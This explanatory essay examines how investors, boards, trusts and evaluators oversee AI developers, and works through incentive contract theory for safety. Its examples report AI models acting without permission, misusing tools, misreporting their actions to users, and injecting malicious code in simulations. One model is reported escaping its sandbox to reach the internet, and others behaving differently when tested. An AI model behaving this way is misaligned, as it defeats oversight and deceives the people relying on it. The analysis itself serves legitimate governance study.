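# Investor Oversight of AI Developers and Incentive Contracts for Safety

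## Who oversees AI developers, and with what instruments

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, take money from investors and answer to boards of directors, as other companies do. They have also publicly committed to safety goals, and investors, boards, trusts, state attorneys general and outside evaluators try to hold them to those goals. The overseers' instruments are pay, control over board seats, rights to information, and terms in charters and agreements. Lawyers and economists developed most of these instruments to make managers earn money for shareholders, rather than to make companies meet safety goals.

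OpenAI's decision to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but held it back on 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, a quality customers pay for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and safety in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) also reported in *OpenAI delays new AI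 model over security concerns*.

These accounts attribute the decision to the company and mention no board vote. The board does have a Safety and Security Committee, and Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported in 2024 that the committee had gained the power to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. If the Astra decision had come before the committee, the directors would have had a finished product and test results, but no estimate of how likely the model was to do serious harm or how much a delay would reduce that risk. The risk of losing customers by waiting was easier to see. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) observed that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

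Economists treat such situations as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but has its own interests and better information. Here the agent is the AI developer and its managers (not the AI system, although the industry also uses "agent" for software that acts by itself). An incentive contract makes the agent's reward depend on some measured result. In the classical model, the principal cannot see the agent's effort and so bases the reward on signals that go along with effort, such as profit. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) traces this model to Bengt Holmström's 1979 work.

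The result must also be verifiable, meaning that a court or other outsider could confirm it. An investor and a founder may both know that a product is poor, but if no judge could establish this, their contract cannot depend on it. When a goal is not verifiable, the parties may instead use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, the share of safety tests that a model passes is a proxy metric for its safety.

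Because no contract covers everything, control rights let their holders decide what the contract leaves open, for example by electing directors or stopping a release. Monitoring rights let their holders see inside the company, for example through audits or by observing board meetings. A director needs access to test results to know when to use a veto, and an observer who has read them but has no vote can do little more than object.

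### The overseers

Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies and typically keep at least a fifth of the profits, so they have a strong interest in those companies rising in value. They bargain for board seats, vetoes and information. Strategic investors have a business interest in the developer besides the return on their shares. Microsoft, for example, has supplied OpenAI with computing power and built products on its models.

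A strategic investor's influence can exceed its formal rights. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reversed itself after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Microsoft seems to have had no formal power over the decision. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* attributes Microsoft's influence to its ability to hire the staff away and to OpenAI's need for future funding. The post itself is more cautious about investors' power, arguing that market pressure towards profit works on average and over long periods, but that in the short run investors often fail even to keep a company from ruining itself, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange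 FTX. It is therefore unclear how far investors could force or prevent the training of a particular model.

A company gains public shareholders when it lists its shares on an exchange. Most want a higher share price. They can vote for directors, put forward proposals, sue in some circumstances, or sell their shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* noted that Anthropic's prospectus names "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Such a disclosure warns buyers of the shares but does not oblige the company to reduce the risk.

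Nonprofit boards and trusts are supposed to put a mission before returns. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects part of Anthropic's board. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino reported on, call such bodies "mission guardians" and doubt that they work. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the agreement with the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold pension holdings in Unilever, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

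Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where Altman stayed and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The evidence is thin, because according to the paper only three companies have ever had guardians who could override investors, Anthropic being the third. It is also impossible to observe how safe OpenAI would have become if its board had done nothing. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because investors have a reason to get rid of guardians who can impose large losses on them.

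State attorneys general, who seek no financial return, supervise charities and can act when charitable assets are diverted from their purpose. Their authority over OpenAI comes from its origin as a nonprofit, and in 2025 they used it to attach safety conditions to the company's restructuring. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might well ask them to modify the agreement if its structure hindered a stock market listing. Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start, so charity law gives the attorneys general no comparable authority over it.

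Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test models and publish their findings, but they hold no shares or votes. The day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the Institute reported on that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did, for instance by inserting malicious code into open-source projects. Officials and customers could use the finding, but the Institute could not use it to stop the release.

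### Where returns and safety diverge

Investors have some interest in safety. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go hand in hand. For many everyday failures this is surely right, since a developer whose model deletes a customer's files will lose the customer. But safety and commercial interests diverge when the harm falls on outsiders or is too improbable to affect the share price. A shareholder can lose only the money invested, however large the damage to everyone else, while delaying a release costs money immediately. Broadly diversified investors are a partial exception, because a catastrophe would also damage the rest of their holdings, but it is an open question whether any of them press developers for this reason.

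There is some evidence of the conflict in practice. Jackson points to signs that investors reacted badly to the industry's talk of safety problems in September 2026. In November, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised an investigation by the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal discussions. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that it may hold back releases even when this is costly. None of this establishes that investors have forced an unsafe release, but it does mean that giving investors more control over a developer need not make the developer safer and could make it less safe.

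### The ordinary venture bargain

Kaplan and Stromberg give the best-documented account of what investors ask for. They collected the contracts for 213 investments that 14 American venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1987 and 1999.

| Term | How it works | Share of the 213 investments |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | Investors pay part of the promised money at closing and the rest when the company meets a condition | 15% |
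| Board seats | Investors hold a majority / founders do / neither does | 25% / 14% / 61% |
| Shift of board control | Investors take control of the board if the company does badly | 18% |
| Founder vesting | Founders forfeit part of their shares if they leave early | 41% |
| Redemption | Investors can demand their money back, typically after five years | 79% |
| Automatic conversion | Investors give up their special rights when the company lists at a high enough price | 95% |

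The investments were small by AI standards (the median commitment was $4.5 million), and the founders of a leading AI company can bargain harder than most, so the percentages describe ordinary deals rather than the terms at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the same logic applies to AI companies. Founders keep or regain control if they do well and lose it to the investors if they do badly. In one contract, the investors gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold. In others, money or shares depended on hiring a chief executive, obtaining a patent, or winning drug approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

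A safety milestone would need an agency like the FDA, which is independent of both parties and decides whether a drug passes. Neither party can dispute its decision. No agency does this for AI models. Jackson approved of the decision on Astra but objected that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

In the study, contracts in volatile industries that spend heavily on research also seemed to rely less on explicit performance targets and more on vesting over time. A founder whose shares vest over time keeps earning them as long as the board keeps the founder on, so the directors judge performance themselves. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that explicit targets are noisier measures of performance in such industries. If investors rely less on targets even for financial performance, they have more reason to do so for AI safety.

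Vetoes and information rights are usually set out in separate agreements. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, publishes model forms, which the law firm Nixon Peabody describes in *Understanding the Investor Rights Agreement* (2025). Under these forms, large investors receive annual and quarterly accounts, may inspect the books, and may send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Steps such as taking on large debts or changing the company's main business need the consent of the directors chosen by the investors. The information is mainly about finances and share ownership, as the law firm Morrison Foerster also notes. The October 2025 revision of the form clarified that a company does not have to create new information for its investors, so an investor with only the standard terms could hardly require a safety test that the developer had not already run.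 These rights typically end when the company goes public. The standard terms do not include safety reports or a veto over releases, though an investor could negotiate for them.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The named benefit can be broad. Anthropic's begins with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to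 watch* (2026).

The duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock is not enough to make a director interested. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this standard in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (analysed in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that raised their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. In such a change of control, directors of an ordinary corporation must pursue the highest value reasonably available. The court held that this rule does not bind directors who must also balance other interests, and it dismissed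 the suit because an informed and disinterested committee had approved the deal.

A board that delays a profitable model on safety grounds is therefore well protected against stockholders who complain about lost revenue. The same provision would protect a board that weighed the risks and released the model. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money, so the case did not test how a court would treat a complaint that directors had given the public benefit too little weight.

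Few people could bring that complaint. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the public benefit's intended beneficiaries, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion in stock. A listing therefore allows many more stockholders to sue, at about the time the early investors' contractual rights to information end. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its promotion of the public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or obtain certification from a third party.

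### Why safety is hard to write into a contract

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because severe harms are rare. This weakens the most obvious incentive contract, which would pay managers a bonus if their models do no serious harm. Suppose that each release by a careless developer carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each release by a careful one a 0.1% chance. After ten releases, the careless developer would still have a clean record with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, compared with 99% for the careful one, so both would very probably collect the bonus. In a report for the US State Department, which TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* covered in 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI similarly argued that the absence of catastrophe so far is no evidence that larger systems will be safe. If a catastrophe did occur, the damage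 would exceed any bonus a manager could repay.

A contract could pay for test results instead, but tests cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some of the policies covered models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive their developers, and the thresholds for action differed between companies. Failures also happen in ways that nobody prevented in advance. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15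 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. In the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so its attacks may have been play-acting. Robert Kirk, who leads the Institute's alignment red team, still found them concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real. For anyone who had tied money to the result, it would be worse if a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

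The developer runs most of the tests and profits when the model passes. It also writes the policy, sets the thresholds and can revise both. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve had some provision for accountability, though METR describes these provisions as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. The Astra decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results, but outsiders learned of those results from OpenAI itself. Jackson notes that OpenAI had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

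Law can narrow this gap a little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a court could establish that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework. The court would find it much harder to establish that a model that passed the test was safe.

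## What incentive theory predicts when safety cannot be measured

An investor who cannot write safety into a contract can still pay a developer for what is easy to measure, such as revenue, and trust the developer to look after safety of its own accord. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this goes wrong. One of their examples is the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' speaking and writing. When paying for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part, economists call it the multitask problem.

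### The multitask model

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent divides effort among several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on all of them together. The principal benefits from the effort but sees only noisy signals of it. Pay is a fixed salary plus a rate for each signal. Because the agent dislikes risk, the principal must pay more on average when pay depends on noisy signals. In models with a single task, this is the usual reason for keeping the rate low.

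A second task adds another reason. Suppose that the principal has a signal for task 1 (say, building products) and none for task 2 (making them safe). If the agent does some of both, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

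The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much safety work the agent drops for each extra unit of product work. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra product work minus the value of the lost safety work. Measuring output perfectly (σ² = 0) makes the denominator equal to 1, but the value of the lost safety work is still subtracted. If the two tasks helped each other, C₁₂ would be negative, and paying for products would also increase safety. That may be true of some work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably. But staff time and computing power used for one task are usually unavailable for the other.

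### A worked example

Let a₁ be a developer's product work and a₂ its safety work. The investor pays a rate b for each unit of a₁ and cannot measure a₂. The developer's cost of effort is a₁²/2 + a₂²/2 + 0.5a₁a₂, where the last term makes the two tasks compete. The developer also cares somewhat about safety for its own sake, and values each unit at 0.6. There is no noise. The developer therefore maximises

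b × a₁ + 0.6 × a₂ − (a₁²/2 + a₂²/2 + 0.5a₁a₂)

The developer adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it brings in, so product effort a₁ and safety effort a₂ satisfy a₁ + 0.5a₂ = b and a₂ + 0.5a₁ = 0.6. Solving these gives a₁ = (b − 0.3)/0.75 and a₂ = (0.6 − 0.5b)/0.75. The developer does no product work if the rate b is below 0.3 and no safety work if it is above 1.2.

| Rate b | Product work a₁ | Safety work a₂ | Benefit less effort cost, if the benefit is a₁ + 3a₂ | Benefit less effort cost, if the benefit is a₁ + a₂ |
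|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If a unit of safety is worth at least twice as much to the investor as a unit of output, the investor should not pay for output at all. When it is worth three times as much, for example, every increase in the rate above 0.3 makes things worse, and a flat salary is best. If the two are worth the same, the best rate is 0.8.

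When the values are equal, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a rate of 0.5 rather than the table's 0.8, because it includes the developer's own satisfaction from safety work in the joint gain. The table includes only the investor's benefit and the cost of effort. Both rates are below 1, which would be the best rate if product work were the only task.

The case for flat pay depends on the developer's private concern for safety. A developer with no such concern would do no safety work whatever the pay rate for output, and would do no work at all on a flat salary. The investor's best option would then be to pay a rate of 1 for output, for a gain of 0.5. When safety is worth three times as much as output, flat pay beats this only if the developer values a unit of safety at more than about 0.17. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume in a footnote that teachers would teach some higher-order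 thinking without any financial reason to do so.

In the example, a developer on flat pay unrealistically does no product work. This happens because safety is worth three times as much as product work and competes for the same attention, so the investor would not want any product work even if it could observe everything the developer did. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result that avoids this problem. In their setting, a homeowner hires a contractor and wants punctuality, which is measurable, as well as courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. The contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay and finds an hour equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. A job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner.

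Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the contractor's attention to speed, because an hour spent on care earns nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task to the other and can follow the homeowner's wishes. A fixed wage is therefore best even if the contractor does not mind risk and the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly. A model's release date is measurable in the same way. Few real tasks are perfect substitutes, so in practice a small bonus would shift only some of the contractor's attention.

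Pay in other industries is broadly consistent with the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive based on sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest. They argue that a franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to protect it, while a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect it. Like franchisees, founders of AI companies own a stake in the business, but the value of their shares leaves out most of the harm a model might do to outsiders. In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) notes the general prediction that explicit performance pay will be absent from jobs where people can easily shift their effort between tasks. These patterns may also have other causes, so they are weaker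 evidence than an experiment would be.

Besides offering flat pay, a principal in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper can restrict the competing activity. For example, an employer who cannot measure an employee's work can forbid private business during office hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to poor measurement. A rule that an AI developer may not sell a model until a fixed list of tests is complete would reduce the reward for rushing, and an outsider could check compliance without knowing how safe the model is.

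Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to people with strong incentives and the other tasks to people with weak incentives. A developer can pay its sales staff by commission and its safety researchers by salary. But the chief executive still decides how much money and computing power each group gets, and nobody can divide that decision between two people with different contracts.

### A safety metric that can be gamed

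The investor could try to correct the imbalance by also paying for a proxy for safety, such as a test score. But the developer knows better than the investor which actions will raise the score. It could train the model on problems that resemble the tests, which would improve the score more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Ignoring product work, suppose the developer chooses how much real safety work, a₂, and how much gaming of the metric, g, to do. Each costs the developer half its square. The score is a₂ + k × g, where k measures how easily gaming raises it. If the investor pays m per point, the developer chooses a₂ = m and g = k × m. The investor values each unit of real safety at 1, so the total gain is m − m²(1 + k²)/2. The best contract maximizes this gain by setting m = 1/(1 + k²).

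If gaming does not raise the score (k = 0), the best rate is the full value of 1, which yields the largest possible gain, 0.5. If gaming raises the score as easily as real work does (k = 1), the best rate falls to 0.5 and the gain halves. At k = 3, the best rate is 0.1 and nine-tenths of the possible gain is lost. An investor who overlooked the gaming and still paid a rate of 1 would cause a loss of 4, since the developer would put three units of effort into gaming for every unit of real safety work.

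*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the extent to which actions that raise the measure differ from those that serve the goal, and risk is the noise in the measure. In the example, a developer who dislikes risk should receive a rate of 1/(1 + k² + rσ²), so more distortion or more noise calls for weaker incentives. Averaging scores over many runs of a set of tests reduces noise but not distortion, because a developer who has trained for the tests will get the same inflated score every time. Since current models can often detect that they are being tested, a stable score is poor evidence that a metric has little distortion.

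A board can instead decide a bonus by its own judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies such bonuses, which a court cannot enforce because it has no formula to apply. The employee has to trust the firm to pay, and the firm has a reason to do so as long as the relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by not paying. Better objective measures can make the relationship more valuable and so lead a firm to rely more on judgement. A board that wanted to link pay to safety, as Microsoft has done with cybersecurity, could use such a bonus. The directors would still need to recognise good safety work, perhaps years before anyone knew whether it had prevented harm.

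### Paying for the absence of disaster

A large disaster is easier to verify than the quality of safety work, so an investor might offer a bonus for avoiding one. The bonus has to be large relative to the cost of care, because a careless developer would usually earn it too. Suppose the bonus is paid after five years without a disaster, and care reduces the annual risk of disaster from 2% to 1%. A careless developer has a 90.4% chance of earning the bonus (0.98⁵), and a careful one has a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵). Care raises the chance by only 4.7 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least about 21 times the five-year cost of care (1/0.047) to make care worthwhile.

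If care costs $100 million, the bonus must be about $2.1 billion. The bonus must be even larger relative to the cost of care when disasters are rarer. If care reduced the yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.01%, the bonus would have to be about 2,000 times the cost.

A penalty could be cheaper for the investor than a bonus, but only if the developer can pay it. Having to pay $2.1 billion after a disaster would give the developer the same reason to take care, and a careful developer would have to pay less than 5% of the time. However, a disaster might bankrupt the developer, and it can't pay more than it has. Economists call this limit on what a party can lose "limited liability." If the developer could pay only $500 million, the investor would have to offer the remaining $1.6 billion as a bonus.

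Limited liability can make it rational for an investor to give up on care that is worth its cost. Because the investor cannot penalize the developer, it expects to pay a careful developer about $2 billion (95.1% of the bonus) for effort that costs $100 million. It could recover part of this by lowering the developer's other pay, but only until that reached zero. Leaving such savings aside, the bonus is worth offering only if a disaster would cost the investor more than about $43 billion, since the bonus lowers the chance of one by 4.7 percentage points. The care itself is worth its cost if a disaster would cost more than $2.1 billion. If the cost of a disaster falls between these two figures, the investor would like the developer to take care but does better by not paying for it.

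The shape of the pay schedule also affects how much risk a manager takes. A stock option pays the amount by which the share price exceeds a set level, and nothing if the price is lower. Suppose a cautious release would certainly bring the price to $100, while a reckless one would bring it to either $0 or $200 with equal probability. A manager with an option set at $100 would get nothing from the cautious release and an even chance of $100 from the reckless one. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies agents who can add risk without changing the average result. If the agent is indifferent to risk and has limited liability, the best contract pays a constant share of the result, which removes the reward for gambling.

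Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, conclude roughly that principals who are especially averse to bad outcomes, such as hospital patients or food safety regulators, should go further and let pay level off as results improve. If pay stopped rising once the share price reached $150, the manager in the example would get $100 for being cautious and an average of $75 for being reckless. A cap weakens the reward for gambling on a dangerous release, but it does not give the manager a reason to look for dangers.

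### Paying for care that an inspector can see

The bonus in the disaster example is so large because the investor learns almost nothing from a clean record. An inspector who can see whether the developer took care can tell the investor much more. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model such inspections with technology platforms as the agents. Each platform decides how much effort to put into its service and whether to take a costly safety step. If it skips the step, harmful side effects occur with probability α, and the principal pays nothing if they do. The principal can also inspect at random, with probability β, and an inspection reveals whether the platform took the step. Payments cannot be negative.

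A platform that takes care receives its pay for certain. One that does not receives it only if it escapes both the inspection and the side effects, which happens with probability (1 − β)(1 − α). For care to be worthwhile, expected pay must therefore be at least

cost of care ÷ (1 − (1 − β)(1 − α))

Without inspections, the denominator is just α. Fallah and Jordan show that if α is small enough, no contract that pays the platform a fixed share of the reward can make it take care, because even the whole reward would be too little. For example, if care costs $100 million and the project is worth $5 billion, no such contract works when α is below 2%.

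Inspections greatly reduce the necessary payment. In the five-year example, where even a careful developer runs some risk, the smallest sufficient bonus changes as follows if an inspection can reveal carelessness and cancel the bonus:

| Chance of an inspection | Smallest sufficient bonus, as a multiple of the cost of care |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 10% | 7.3 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The first few inspections provide most of the benefit. Fallah and Jordan also find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal should inspect less and pay more. When care becomes more expensive, the principal should again pay more, but the best inspection frequency can rise or fall, because higher pay may make some inspections unnecessary.

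A principal with several agents and few inspectors may pay more to the agents that are hard to inspect instead of inspecting them. An agent can therefore gain by making itself hard to inspect. This gives an investor in an AI developer a reason to agree on access to staff, records and models before handing over the money.

These results assume that care is either taken or not, and that an inspection always reveals which. Inspectors at an AI company, such as the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could more easily confirm that a promised test took place than that the precautions were sufficient. If inspectors miss carelessness half the time, a 50% chance of inspection is only as effective as a 25% chance of a perfect one, and the required bonus would rise from 2.0 to 3.7 times the cost of care.

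Another formal model with an AI developer as the agent assumes even more about measurement. In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024), the user is the principal and the developer chooses between high and low "ethical alignment". High alignment costs the developer more but tends to bring larger benefits. The user cannot observe the developer's choice, but both parties can observe the benefits and base payments on them.

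Yoo and Giannetti find that if the developer is indifferent to risk, the user can do as well as if it could see everything. The contract gives the developer all the benefits, less a fixed amount that goes to the user. The developer then gains or loses the full value of its choice, so it chooses well. Economists call this selling the project to the agent.

The proof is correct given its assumptions, but those assumptions remove the difficulty. Benefits would have to include every harm the AI system avoided, and both parties would have to be able to measure them and put them into a contract. After a catastrophe, the benefits would be hugely negative, and the developer would have to be able to pay that amount. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that selling the project to the agent works only if the agent's wealth does not limit what it can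 pay. Yoo and Giannetti list other limits, including the assumption that developers respond rationally to incentives.

### Allocating decisions instead of results

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the AI system as the agent, but their reasons why contracts leave gaps also apply to companies. The parties may fail to foresee a situation, or decide that drafting a term for it would cost too much. They may be unable to describe a result clearly or prove it to a court. They may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. A contract about the safety of a model that nobody has trained yet has gaps for all of these reasons.

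The economic theory of incomplete contracts deals with what parties can do about the gaps in their contracts. It began in the summer of 1983, when Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart wondered why a company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Hart recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2016), that the question was about the limits of contracts. Their answer was that the buyer acquires control rights over the other company's assets, which Hart calls residual control rights. He says that these rights, like any other good, can be distributed more or less efficiently. Sometimes one owner should have them all, and sometimes it is better to divide them. Grossman and Hart published a formal model in 1986, and Hart developed it further with John Moore.

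*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) applies this approach to a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur who has no money. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things. Aghion and Bolton asked whether a contract could make the two want the same decisions and, if not, who should have control.

A numerical example shows why it matters who has control. Suppose that releasing a model now would earn the investor $100 million and delaying it would earn $70 million. The founder receives no money either way but worries about harm, and values a delay at $50 million if the model is dangerous and $10 million if it is sound. The combined value to both parties is higher with a delay if the model is dangerous ($120 million against $100 million) and with an immediate release if it is sound ($100 million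 against $80 million). The founder knows whether the model is dangerous, but the contract cannot depend on this.

If the investor has control, it releases the model in both cases. The founder would pay the $30 million that a delay costs the investor, but doesn't have the money. If the founder has control, the investor can offer up to $30 million for an immediate release. The founder will refuse if the model is dangerous and accept if it is sound, so both decisions are efficient. Founder control works here because the founder cares about safety and the investor has money to bargain with. A founder who cared most about the fame of being first would use the same control to release the dangerous model.

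Control can also depend on a signal, such as the fall in net worth that gave investors extra board seats in one of Kaplan and Stromberg's venture contracts. An AI developer's charter could similarly give a safety committee the final say over any model that scored above a threshold in a test for help with biological weapons. The test would only have to show that a model needed closer examination, which is easier than measuring how safe it is. The developer would still have a reason to keep the score just below the threshold. Aghion and Bolton's main result about this kind of contingent control also requires an additional condition, according to a comment that shares their paper's title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, so the theory does not support such control in every case.

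The theory's foundations are also disputed. According to VoxEU's article on Hart's work, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led to a major change in his research. Roughly, they argued that parties who both know a fact can make a contract depend on it even if a court cannot verify it. The contract can require each party to report the fact, with payments that make it in their interest to report honestly. If such contracts work, control rights matter less. The argument is weaker for AI safety, because the investor does not know how safe the model is, and often the developer doesn't either.

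### The controller's own motives

Giving someone control removes the need to measure safety in advance, but the decision then depends on what that person wants. In the worked example, an investor who placed no value on safety would set the rate at 1.2, the point at which safety work stops. The same investor would be unlikely to use a veto to delay a profitable model. Critics can therefore object that control rights only shift the problem from the developer's motives to the controller's.

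The objection is valid, but some motives are easier to verify than safety is. A court can establish whether a trustee owns shares in the company, receives a bonus for revenue or works for a major customer. Excluding people with such interests removes one source of bias, though trustees may still have others, such as loyalty to the colleagues who appointed them. A controller can also decide after seeing the test results for a particular model. That decision may be better than the result of applying a formula written two years earlier, even if the controller's motives are imperfect.

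Dividing control offers some further protection. Suppose two bodies must both approve a release, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects a sound model 20% of the time, the developer will hold back 36% of its sound models. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both bodies rely on the developer's own tests.

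Another reply is to choose people for their motives. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) analyse a firm that hires a manager to divide resources between two goals, one of which it measures much better than the other. The manager has information about the choice that the firm lacks. Strong pay for the well-measured goal encourages the manager to use this information, but also draws too many resources towards that goal. Increasing the pay for the poorly measured goal would encourage gaming. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the firm should hire someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm itself does, and then pay strongly for the other one. The manager's preferences are "misaligned" with the firm's, but they partly offset the distortion that the pay creates.

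In the worked example, when output and safety are equally valuable and the developer values a unit of safety at 0.6, the best rate for output is 0.8, which yields a gain of 0.59. If the developer valued safety at 1, the best rate would rise to 1 and the gain to 0.67, the most that even a fully informed investor could achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is usually an argument for weak incentives, but it allows strong ones when the developer cares enough about safety.

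An AI company that pays its managers mostly in shares and barely rewards safety might therefore be acting sensibly if the managers care a great deal about safety. A company that only pretends to care might pay its managers the same way, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart from pay alone. Chaigneau and Sahuguet discuss the same ambiguity at companies that have made environmental and social commitments but give executives little incentive to meet them.

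The firm must also be able to recognise the right managers. Founders who want to attract researchers, donors or favourable regulation have good reason to say they care about safety whether or not they do. The result also does not hold in every case. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the firm should hire a manager who shares its own preferences if its measures are uninformative about both goals or fully reveal performance on both.

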